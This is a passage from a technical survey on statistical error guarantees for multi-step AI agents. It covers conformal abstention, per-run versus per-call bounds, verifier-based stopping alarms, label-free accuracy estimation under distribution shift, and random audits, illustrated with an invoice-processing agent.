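Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, need only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer the system actually gives. The questions and correct answers may come from an adversary that reacts to earlier rounds, and the method doesn't assume that a safe threshold will stay safe.

The algorithm treats the choice of threshold as a multi-armed bandit problem and tries to minimize regret, its shortfall from the best single threshold in hindsight. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also gives information about many thresholds at once. If the system answered with confidence 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have produced the same answer and received the same feedback. If it abstained, every threshold above its confidence would have abstained too. With $|H|$ thresholds, using this information cuts the regret from order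 $\sqrt{T|H|\ln|H|}$ to $\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, a tenfold reduction for 100 thresholds.

Lee and colleagues then convert regret into a limit on excess errors, meaning errors beyond a share $\alpha$ of the answers given. For $N$ answers in $T$ rounds,

$$\text{excess errors}\ \le\ \frac{N+(1+\lambda)\,\text{regret}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the algorithm weighs errors against abstentions. With $T=10{,}000$, 100 thresholds and $\lambda=100$, this comes to about 270 excess errors for 5,000 answers, ignoring constants, or 5 points above the target. If the system gives only 500 answers, it can exceed the target by 44 points. Low coverage weakens the guarantee here, just as it does for a bound on the accepted-error rate. The limit also applies only to the whole horizon, and a user who approves a wrong answer makes it count as right.

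### A labelled batch after each change

Checking calls in batches may be easier than checking every one. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for language models that choose among fixed options, such as where to send a support ticket. After each change in conditions, the system receives a labelled batch, may fine-tune the model, and uses Learn then Test to certify a new threshold for those conditions. It assigns later inputs to the most similar known conditions. It uses a conservative threshold for unfamiliar inputs and after an alarm from its drift monitors.

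The certificate holds with 90% confidence if the batch and the later inputs are exchangeable. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and report measurements instead. With a 10% target, their method's error rate among answers exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 15 for a certified threshold on the highest option probability. The improvement came from a better risk score, which a small model learned from several signs of uncertainty. Matching inputs to known conditions made little difference.

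Certifying a 10% target at that confidence requires at least 22 accepted answers without an error, and a 1% target requires at least 230. For the invoice agent, those 230 answers would have to come from separate runs, since calls within a run depend on each other. Until the accountants at Company B have marked that many answers, the company must either let the agent post entries without a certificate or do the work by hand.

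## Whether guarantees on single steps carry over to whole action sequences

Most of the bounds so far limit the error rate per call, but an auditor would ask how many runs went wrong. Suppose Company A has certified that at most 1% of accepted calls are wrong, and every run has 50 accepted calls. Runs then contain at most 0.5 wrong calls on average, but the share of runs that go wrong depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If each bad run contains exactly one wrong call, up to 50% of runs go wrong. This is the union bound, which adds up the chances of the separate errors. If errors are independent, the maximum is $1-0.99^{50}=39.5\%$. If every call in a bad run is wrong, the maximum is 1%.

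False alarms add up in the same way, as with the separate 5% tests that interrupt 92% of faultless runs.

Company A could aim for 5% per run by certifying 0.1% per call. At 95% confidence that takes

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

calls without an error, each from a different run. The company has only 500 marked runs. One call from each, all of them correct, would certify about 0.6% per call, which the union bound turns into 30% per run.

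### Calibrated steps and an uncalibrated run

Developers often estimate a run's chance of success by multiplying the agent's confidence at each step. This can fail even when every step's confidence is calibrated, meaning that steps with a stated confidence of 90% succeed 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an agent that takes two steps, both decided by a single flip of a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. In the other, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a constant confidence of 50% is calibrated, and the product is 25%. The true chance that both steps succeed is 50% in the first version and zero in the second. No formula that uses only the step confidences can be right in both versions,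 because those confidences are identical.

The correct product uses conditional probabilities. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance that a run of $T$ steps succeeds is then

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t),$$

whatever the dependence between steps. The trouble is estimating the later factors, because only runs with a clean record up to that point provide evidence. If each $\lambda_t$ is 5%, about 40 of Company A's 500 runs reach call 50 without an error.

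Lin and colleagues also work out how far the simple product can stray. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ the chance that all earlier steps succeed, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between success at step $k$ and a clean record before it. Then

$$1-\lambda_k\;=\;p_k+\rho_k\left[p_k(1-p_k)\left(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\right)\right]^{1/2}.$$

The term $1/R_{k-1}$ grows as fewer runs remain free of errors, so a weak correlation has more effect in longer runs. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and $\rho_k$ is 0.1 throughout, about 74% of runs succeed, against 60.5% under independence. Lin and colleagues found positive correlation in agents playing a simulated household game. With such correlation, the product of the true success rates underestimates the chance that a whole run succeeds. If a product of stated confidences is far too high, positive correlation cannot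 be the reason, and a developer should check the confidences themselves.

### Errors that the agent can repair

These formulas assume that a run succeeds only if every step does. An agent that posts a wrong amount, notices it in the ledger and reverses the entry violates this assumption. The union bound still holds if every failed run contains at least one wrong step, but it becomes looser with every error the agent repairs.

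One way to restore the product is to count a step as successful if the run can still be saved afterwards. A wrong posting then counts as a success and a wrong payment as a failure. But the step alone isn't enough to determine its label, and deciding whether a run can still be saved is about as hard as predicting whether it will succeed.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for locating the decisive error in a failed run, the earliest one from which the system could not recover. One method starts at the last step and extends a stretch of steps backwards until a score for whether the stretch contains the error would pass a calibrated threshold. If failed runs are exchangeable, the stretch contains the decisive error in at least $1-\alpha$ of them. The system then returns to the state before the stretch and tries again. Calibration requires failed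 runs in which someone has marked the decisive error, and the method can be applied to a new run only after someone notices that it failed. The invoice agent could restore a ledger this way, but it could not reverse a payment.

### Compounding error in imitation

An error can also cause more errors instead of being repaired. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded state-action pair as an ordinary labelled example.

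Suppose the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it to a state that appears in no recording, where nothing limits its errors. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps in a run of $H$ steps is then

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{h-1}(H-h+1)\ \lesssim\ \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

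*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) presents this bound, which Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a 50-step run has 10.9 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent. A 100-step run has 37 on average.

When a policy learns to copy an expert, the bound on its number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run length $H$. Until its first mistake, the policy sees only what the expert would have seen. If its error rate per step in those situations is $\varepsilon$, the chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$, by the union bound. If a run counts only as a success or a failure, this bound still applies, because further mistakes after the first don't increase the number of failed runs.

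Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even the factor $H$ can disappear. Their argument is simplest when the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, including the expert's own policy, and 500 recorded runs. A candidate that would depart from the expert in more than 2% of runs has at most a $0.98^{500}$ chance of matching all 500 recordings, so the chance that at least one such candidate matches them all is below 5%. A learner that picks a policy matching every recording therefore departs from the expert in at most 2% of runs, with 95% confidence. Because the argument counts whole runs instead of steps, this bound is the same whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

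The table gives the bounds for deterministic experts, ignoring constants. Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $\Pi$ the set of candidate policies, and $\Pi_h$ the set of candidate rules for step $h$.

| Largest possible payoff | One policy shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ for the whole run | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |
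| 1 for each step | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |

The factor $H$ reappears in the last column because choosing among 1,000 candidate rules at each of 50 steps gives $1{,}000^{50}$ candidate policies. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as runs got longer.

The result assumes that the candidates include the expert's policy, which is a strong assumption for a language model copying an accountant. It also weakens for experts who act partly at random, and if payoffs can reach 1 per step, the quadratic growth is then unavoidable without further conditions. One such condition, similar to repair, is that an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the damage. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors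 can still compound when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. The result also requires the recorded runs to come from the environment in which the copy will act, an assumption that SeqRejectron relaxes.

### The whole run as one case

Abstention rules can use the same method. Company A gives each recorded run one score and one label, right or wrong, and calibrates on runs. If the threshold is fixed in advance, 59 accepted runs without a failure certify with 95% confidence that the selective risk per run is at most 5%, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. This requires far fewer cases than 2,995, although a run is less likely to be flawless than a call. If 1% of accepted runs fail, the company has a 55% chance of seeing 59 successes in a row.

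The remaining difficulty is timing. A score that needs the complete run arrives after the payment has gone out.

### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores of any verifier into an alarm that can stop a run midway. The verifier, typically a second language model, rates the run so far after each action. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and limits the share of runs it stops among those that would have succeeded.

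Its evidence after step $t$ is a density ratio. This measures how much more likely the scores $S_1,\dots,S_t$ are in a failing run than in a successful one. By Bayes' rule,

$$M_t=\frac{\Pr(\text{fail}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}{\Pr(\text{succeed}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{succeed})}{\Pr(\text{fail})}.$$

A simple classifier, trained on past runs for each step, estimates the first fraction. Suppose 70% of runs succeed, and after call 12 the classifier estimates a 25% chance of success. The first fraction, the odds of failure, is then 0.75/0.25 = 3, the second is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and their product $M_{12}$ is 7.

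With exact densities, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would allow an alarm at $1/\alpha$ without any further data. Among all e-processes it would also grow fastest, on a logarithmic scale, in runs that are going to fail. But a classifier only estimates the ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from a separate batch of labelled runs:

1. Take the $n$ successful runs in the batch and record the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each.
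2. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest $k$ for which a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $1-\alpha$ reaches $k$ with probability at most $\delta$.
4. Use the $k$-th maximum as the threshold, and stop a new run as soon as $M_t$ exceeds it.

Using each run's maximum score makes the method work at every step. A run sets off an alarm at some point exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so one comparison per run covers all 50 checks. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, the method stops at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, however long they are. This holds for any score, even a bad one, provided that successful runs in use resemble those in the calibration batch.

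The procedure requires $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$, where $n$ is the number of successful runs. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs, and the threshold is then the highest maximum among them. With 93 runs, the threshold can be the second highest. The experiments split an overall allowance of 5% into $\alpha=4.5\%$ and $\delta=0.5\%$, which raises the minimum to 116 successful runs. They also use half of the labelled runs to train the classifiers. The labels only need to record whether the final result was right, not whether each step was.

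Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematical and factual questions, with two tool-using agents and a model that reasons step by step. The verifiers were weak at separating successful from failing runs, with AUROCs between 59% and 70%. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on all six sets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with the false-alarm rate limited to 40%.

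| Alarm based on | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, cut off at 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated density ratio with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with the binomial threshold | 12% | 36% |

The second row slightly exceeds the limit, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The last row stays within it but misses most failures, so the density ratio is worth using. A 40% limit is very loose, though, and few companies would accept a monitor that stops 31% of their sound invoice runs.

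The savings from early stopping look modest too. On one set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's correct answers while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would have kept the same share of correct answers while using 86% of the tokens.

Recalibrating the verifier does not replace a threshold of this kind. In an example from the paper, a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. A rule that stops every run with a chance below 1% stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because about half of all successes come from the larger group.

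### The weakest step as the score of the run

*E-valuator* needs a verifier, whereas an earlier method, KnowNo, uses the agent's own confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, which is for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. At each step, a language model proposes four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a confidence to each of the five. The robot keeps the options whose confidence is above a threshold. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or halts the robot if the right option is missing.

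Ren and colleagues set the conformal threshold using the model's lowest confidence in the correct option across the steps of each calibration run. If the lowest such confidence in a new run is above the threshold, then so is the confidence at every other step, and the prediction set always includes the correct option. The robot can therefore apply the threshold one step at a time without knowing what comes later.

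The contexts in the calibration runs all follow from correct earlier actions. Imitators can fail once they leave the expert's path, but that does not matter here because the robot, with human help, also takes only correct actions until its first miss. That miss already counts as a failure.

The guarantee is that at least $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks succeed, with 99% confidence over the 400 calibration scenarios that Ren and colleagues typically use. It assumes that the person always answers correctly, that each step has one correct option in the basic version, and that new scenarios come from the same distribution. Longer tasks lead to more questions because the lowest of 50 confidences is usually well below a typical one, so the threshold drops and more options survive at each step. Ren and colleagues report that their method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared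 it with.

Tasks that the robot completes with help count as successes, so the guarantee does not separately limit the failure rate on tasks it does without help. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, a robot that asks for no help on a fifth of its tasks could fail half of those and still meet the guarantee.

*ToolChain-CRC* combines the step scores differently. If $S_j$ is the estimated risk of step $j$, the score of the run is

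$$S=1-\prod_{j}(1-S_j).$$

Fifty steps with a 2% risk each give a score of 64%. The coin example shows why this score would be unreliable as a probability, but conformal risk control uses only the order of the scores. It accepts runs that score below a threshold, chosen so that the accepted-error rate is at most $\alpha$ on average.

The paper's best argument is that the score should cover the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A run can end with a correct-looking answer after a failed lookup or an unsupported source. For example, the invoice agent's closing summary might balance even though one payment went to the wrong supplier. A threshold on confidence in the final answer cannot control such failures unless that confidence reflects them.

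When runs differ from the calibration runs, *ToolChain-CRC* adds a margin that depends on how far the runs have drifted and how fast risk can change with drift. Both quantities must be estimated. In one of the paper's tests under shift, the margin was 67.5 percentage points against a target of 8%, so it served as a warning rather than a useful bound. The paper also describes an alarm for use during a run, but its formula requires each step's realized loss, which a deployed agent usually does not know.

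### Error budgets for runs that may stop early

A guarantee that holds at each fixed step may not hold when a system chooses when to stop. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have three language models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds and compute a conformal set of answers after each. The set from any fixed round contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not carry over to the natural rule of stopping at the first round whose set contains a single answer. Sets that have lost the correct answer are more likely to be small, so the rule is more likely to select them. The union bound over the four rounds guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 20%.

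The simple fix is to give each round a quarter of the budget, or 1.25%. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, divide the budget unevenly, so that a model that searches for documents can settle easy questions early and keep some of the budget for hard ones. They choose the split on a separate set of questions. The resulting sets should contain the correct answer, or the label "Can't Answer" if the model never produced it, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under exchangeability. Measured set coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly all their tests, and on one set of questions the average number of turns fell from 3 to 1.8.

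Those tests had at most three turns, and the sets were often too large to act on. On HotpotQA, one model's sets averaged more than ten answers. Splitting the error allowance equally across steps also requires more labelled runs as the sequences get longer. An allowance of 5% over 50 calls leaves 0.1% for each, and a conformal threshold at that level requires at least 999 labelled runs. Using one score per run, such as the maximum or minimum of its step scores, avoids splitting the allowance.

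### False alarms, misses and failures among accepted runs

*E-valuator*'s guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit the share of failing runs that go unnoticed instead. To keep that share to at most 5% with 95% confidence, the calibration batch must contain at least 59 failed runs.

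Even a limit on misses does not settle how many accepted runs fail. Let $f$ be the share of all runs that fail, $m$ the share of failing runs that the monitor misses, and $s$ the share of successful runs that it passes. The selective risk is

$$\frac{mf}{mf+s(1-f)}.$$

Take a monitor that misses 10% of failures and passes 60% of successes. The table follows 1,000 runs at two companies.

| Runs that fail | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Selective risk |
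|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 420 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The monitor is equally good at both companies, but the agent is worse at the second, so the proportion of failures among accepted runs is six times as high there. A 10% limit on misses still caps the accepted-error rate at 10%, since $mf$ cannot exceed $m$, and both companies stay under that cap.

*E-valuator*'s own figures show the same pattern. On HotpotQA, it missed 22% of failing runs and passed 69% of successful ones. At those rates, the selective risk would be 12% for an agent that fails in 30% of its runs and 56% for one that fails in 80%.

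The live test in *ToolChain-CRC* comes close to the second row of the table. An agent answered questions from retrieved passages, and in the shifted half of the test retrieval failed on 91% of tasks. The fixed threshold on whole runs, which the exchangeability theorem covers, had an accepted-error rate (accepted failures as a share of all runs) of 22.9%, well above the 8% target. The full method, which adjusts for drift, reduced this to 5.5% but intervened on 86.4% of tasks. Its selective risk, the share of accepted runs that failed, was therefore about 40% (5.5% divided by 13.6%).

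## What can be concluded when no outcome is labelled

Calibrating on whole runs still requires labelled runs that resemble the new ones. Suppose Company B records every invoice the agent reads, every call it makes and every confidence score, but never learns whether any call was right. No method can put a useful upper limit on the agent's error rate from these records alone.

### Two companies with the same records

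Suppose software licences account for 10% of the calls the agent accepts at Company B. The agent books all of them as expenses and gets every other accepted call right. Its error rate is zero if Company B treats licences as expenses, and 10% if it treats them as assets. The invoices, calls, tool responses and scores are identical in both cases.

A method that uses only these records reports any given limit equally often in both worlds. If more than 5% of the limits it reports in the first world are below 10%, the same is true in the second, where those limits are false. To be right with 95% confidence in both worlds, it must report a limit of at least 10% at least 95% of the time, even where the agent makes no mistakes. Collecting more records doesn't help. If the rules could have changed for every kind of invoice, the only valid limit would be 100%.

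Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The old labelled distribution and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they allow just one relationship between inputs and correct answers.

Unlabelled data can leave the error rate undetermined even when the shift is known to be either covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, and the same problem can arise with invoices. Suppose Company A receives equally many invoices for goods and for services. A delivery address appears on 90% of the goods invoices and 30% of the services invoices. The agent answers "goods" when there is an address and "services" otherwise, so it is wrong 20% of the time. At Company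 B, the share of invoices with an address rises from 60% to 84%, which is consistent with both kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, invoices with and without an address are each as likely to be for goods as before, and the error rate is 23%. Under label shift, goods invoices are more common but each type of invoice is as likely to have an address as before, and the error rate is 12%.

An assumption or a new kind of observation can distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well. PQ learning, for example, assumes one fixed correct rule from a known class. Recordings of the states an expert passes through would be a new kind of observation, and at Company B they would show what state its own accountants leave the ledger in.

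### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which assumes that if the share of calls scoring below a confidence threshold equals the error rate before the shift, it also does afterwards. If the agent is wrong on 4% of Company A's calls, the developer finds the confidence score that 4% of those calls fall below, say 0.80. If 11% of Company B's calls score below 0.80, the estimated error rate there is 11%.

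In the original tests, ATC's estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average for newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes. When the new images showed subtypes absent from training, such as new breeds of a known animal, it was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average, depending on the dataset. The double-tax shift leaves confidence unchanged, so ATC's estimate of the error rate for accepted calls would stay at 0.2% while the true rate rose to 30%.

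### Agreement between models

Another approach trains a second model on the same data with different random choices and uses the rate at which the two disagree as the error estimate. Under any shift, the disagreement rate is a lower limit on the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model is wrong whenever they give different answers to a question with one correct answer. An upper limit on that sum requires an assumption about how often both models make the same mistake, and models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes.

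In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored each estimator on how well it ranked the models by true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed ranking.

| New data | ATC | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with digital corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
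| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Portraits, mostly of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays from the worst-served subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The portraits resemble the double-tax case. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models tended to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Even a perfect ranking of the models would only show which is better, but Company B needs to know how often its one agent is wrong.

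Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, measured how far performance estimates made without labels were from the true values. Averaged over 18 settings, estimates based on disagreement between two models were off by 14.9 points, and ATC was off by 8.5. Their own method, which blends in the predictions of a broadly trained outside model, was off by 6.5. The best competing method, which used no outside model, was off by 6.7, so the outside model helped little here. None of these estimates is accurate enough to support a 1% error target.

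*NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares several reasoning paths from one language model. Answers with low agreement were typically wrong 40% to 70% of the time, while unanimous answers were generally wrong less than 15% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding when to abstain, but a 15% error rate among unanimous answers would be far too high for payments.

### An error bound from a hostile critic

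Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit. Write $P$ for the old distribution, $Q$ for the new one and $y^*$ for the correct rule. For any other rule $h$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(f,h)=\Pr_Q[f\ne h]-\Pr_P[f\ne h].$$

The classifier's new error rate is exactly its old one plus $\Delta(f,y^*)$. Since $y^*$ is unknown at Company B, the method trains a critic $h$ to agree with $f$ on old inputs and disagree as much as possible on new ones, like the rivals in Rejectron. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

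$$\text{err}_Q(f)\le\widehat{\text{err}}_P(f)+\hat\Delta(f,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Pn_Q}},$$

where hats mark estimates from $n_P$ old labelled and $n_Q$ new unlabelled examples. With 500 of each and $\delta=1\%$, the last term alone is 15 points. Getting it down to one point takes about 115,000 of each.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the correct rule is not chosen to make a particular classifier look bad, so a critic trained for that purpose should make it look worse than the correct rule does. This assumption is plausible, but they also point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself. Without new labels, support for the assumption comes from its record on past shifts.

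That record is good. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) repeated the comparison with a variant that no longer trains the critic to disagree where old and new inputs overlap. The critics in the table take the classifier's logits as input.

| Method | Cases in which it did not overstate accuracy | Average gap from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 29% | 6.6 points |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 99% | 15.3 points |
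| Overlap-aware variant | 93% | 11.9 points |

ATC's estimates are closer on average but usually too optimistic, whereas a safety limit should err toward pessimism. The table excludes classifiers trained to represent old and new inputs similarly. For those, the original bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure, which occurs because such training hides the differences that a critic relies on.

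On the double-tax shift, a critic that disagrees with the agent only on tax-inclusive invoices has a discrepancy of 29.8 points. Adding the old error rate of 0.2% gives the correct 30%, before the sampling term. But Company B's invoices also name different suppliers, so a flexible enough critic could disagree with the agent on every call there and raise the limit to 100%. Restricting the critics, as Rosenfeld and Garg do by using linear ones, tightens the limit but requires a stronger assumption.

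A critic still can't detect a change in accounting rules. If licences are equally common at both companies, the critic gains nothing by disagreeing on them, because the penalty at Company A cancels the gain. Mishra and Liu's general bound includes a term for a changed rule, but they set it to zero because computing it requires labels from the new distribution.

### Alarms for shift and alarms for harm

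A monitor can validly test whether the inputs have changed because it observes them, but testing whether the change does harm requires outcomes. A new invoice font changes the inputs but may cause no errors, while the change in licence accounting causes errors with no visible shift in the inputs.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a detector that monitors coverage, the fraction of inputs that pass a confidence threshold. It adapts the guaranteed-risk algorithm to count how many old inputs pass, so it doesn't need to know which answers were right. If 900 of 1,000 calls pass at Company A, coverage there is at least about 88% with 95% confidence. The detector computes several such lower limits and compares them with coverage in a window of recent inputs. Coverage is unlikely to fall below a limit while the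 source is unchanged, so repeated violations are evidence of a shift.

That guarantee concerns only the source of the inputs. If coverage falls to 70% because the agent declines invoices it can't read, selective risk may not have risen. The double-tax shift leaves coverage unchanged and does not trigger an alarm.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* introduces the Detectron, a test that also uses critics. The critics are a small group of classifiers trained to perform well on the old labelled data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a few new inputs. The test repeats this training 100 times with held-out old inputs in place of the new ones, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs. With ten tissue slides from a different hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time. On a subtler shift in small photographs,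 it detected the shift 37% of the time with ten images and 83% with 50.

The Detectron's 5% false-alarm rate applies when old and new inputs come from the same distribution. An alarm therefore means that the inputs have shifted in a way that allows different answers. Such a shift is more closely related to harm than a fall in coverage is, and the Detectron could detect the double-tax shift. However, the deployed model may still be right on every disputed input.

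Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to track the errors themselves. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the first model's errors, then choose a cutoff above which it flags an input. In the right-or-wrong case, their argument is

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{wrong}]\ \ge\ \Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{flagged}]-\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{flagged and right}]\ \ge\ \Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{flagged}]-\Pr_{\text{old}}[\text{flagged and right}].$$

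The second step assumes that flags on correct calls have not become more common. Suppose 6% of Company A's calls are wrong and 1% are correct but flagged. If the monitor flags 15% of calls at Company B, then under this assumption at least 14% of calls there must be wrong. Confidence limits that hold at every moment account for sampling error and let the operator check after each call.

If the assumption holds, this method controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The assumption fails if the second model flags a new layout that the agent reads correctly. The method also doesn't guarantee detection, because the second model may not flag new errors. Amoukou and colleagues trained each income predictor on 2014 census data from one US state and applied it to other states and years. About 2% of the monitor's alarms were false. It caught 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm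 was weak evidence that the predictor was still accurate.

### A judge in place of the accountant

Company B could have a language model judge each call and treat its verdicts as labels. The calibration proofs would still work, but, as in verifier-based certificates, they would bound how often the model rejects a call rather than how often the call is wrong.

Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 actions and flags 20 of them, or 2%, as wrong. If it misses a third of all errors and never flags a correct action, there are 30 errors in total, including 10 among the 980 actions it approved. The true error rate is then 3%, but a certificate based on its verdicts would converge to about 2% as the judge reviewed more actions.

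In general, if the judge catches a share $s$ of errors and objects to a share $f$ of correct actions, a reported rate $r$ implies a true rate of

$$e=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=2/3$ and $f=1\%$, a report of 2% implies a true error rate of 1.5%. Company A could measure $s$ and $f$ using its accountants' labels, but both can change in the move. If the judge misreads tax-inclusive invoices just as the agent does, $s$ might fall to 10%. With no false objections ($f=0$), a report of 2% would then mean that 20% of actions are wrong.

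A stronger judge helps only if it has information the agent lacks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests whether a second language model's predictions can reveal the first one's errors. For one pair of models with nearly equal ability, the signal had an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance. The paper leaves multi-step reasoning at scale to future work. A judge that reads only the agent's records gives the same verdicts in both licence worlds, however capable it is, but a judge with access to Company B's accounting manual could give different ones.

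### A small random audit

A small number of labels can distinguish between possibilities that millions of unlabelled invoices cannot. Suppose licences make up 10% of accepted calls and the agent gets them all wrong. If an accountant checks 29 accepted calls chosen at random, the chance of finding no errors is $0.9^{29}\approx4.7\%$.

Judge scores can make an audit go further. Suppose the judge scores all $N=100{,}000$ actions from one quarter, and accountants check $n=500$ drawn at random, each from a different run. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge reports action $i$ as wrong, and $W_i$ be 1 if it really is wrong. The corrected estimate is

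$$\hat e=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}(W_i-J_i).$$

The first term is the judge's reported rate, and the second estimates how far off that rate is. Because the audited actions are a random sample, the second term corrects for the judge's mistakes on average, whatever their cause. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, does not require the judge to be accurate.

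If the judge's scores give an error rate of 2%, and the accountants audit 500 actions and find five errors the judge approved and no false objections, the estimate is $2\%+5/500=3\%$. Its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for the audit alone, which would need roughly three times as many actions to be as precise. With a poor judge, the estimate is still unbiased but can be less precise than the audit alone.

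Company B's true error rate is at most the reported rate plus the share of actions that are wrong but approved. Five such actions in 500 put that share below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, so the true error rate is below 4.1%. The audit alone, with 15 errors in 500, would give an upper limit of about 4.6%.

The sample has to be random. If accountants check only the payments that suppliers complain about, they will miss the overpayments that suppliers quietly keep. They can check large payments more often if they know each payment's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

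The estimate is valid only for the population the accountants sampled, here one quarter's accepted actions at Company B. Applying it to next quarter's suppliers requires assuming that they resemble this quarter's. If the developers lower the confidence threshold to let the agent act more often, the estimate doesn't cover the newly accepted actions, because the audit sampled only actions accepted at the old threshold.

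## Stopping rules learned from unlabelled expert trajectories

An audit requires accountants to judge the agent's calls, but Company B may already have a cheaper source of information. Its accountants process invoices every day, and software can record what they see without recording their actions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al.) proves that such recordings can be enough to learn when an agent should halt, even if Company B's systems respond to actions in completely different ways. This is the closest published result to a guarantee for a multi-step agent under arbitrary shift with no labelled outcomes.

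### Recordings without actions

The setting has a training environment and a test environment with the same states, actions, costs and maximum number of steps $H$. The way one state leads to the next may differ without limit. The learner receives:

- $m$ runs by an expert in the training environment, with the state and the action at each step
- $n$ runs by the same expert in the test environment, with the states only

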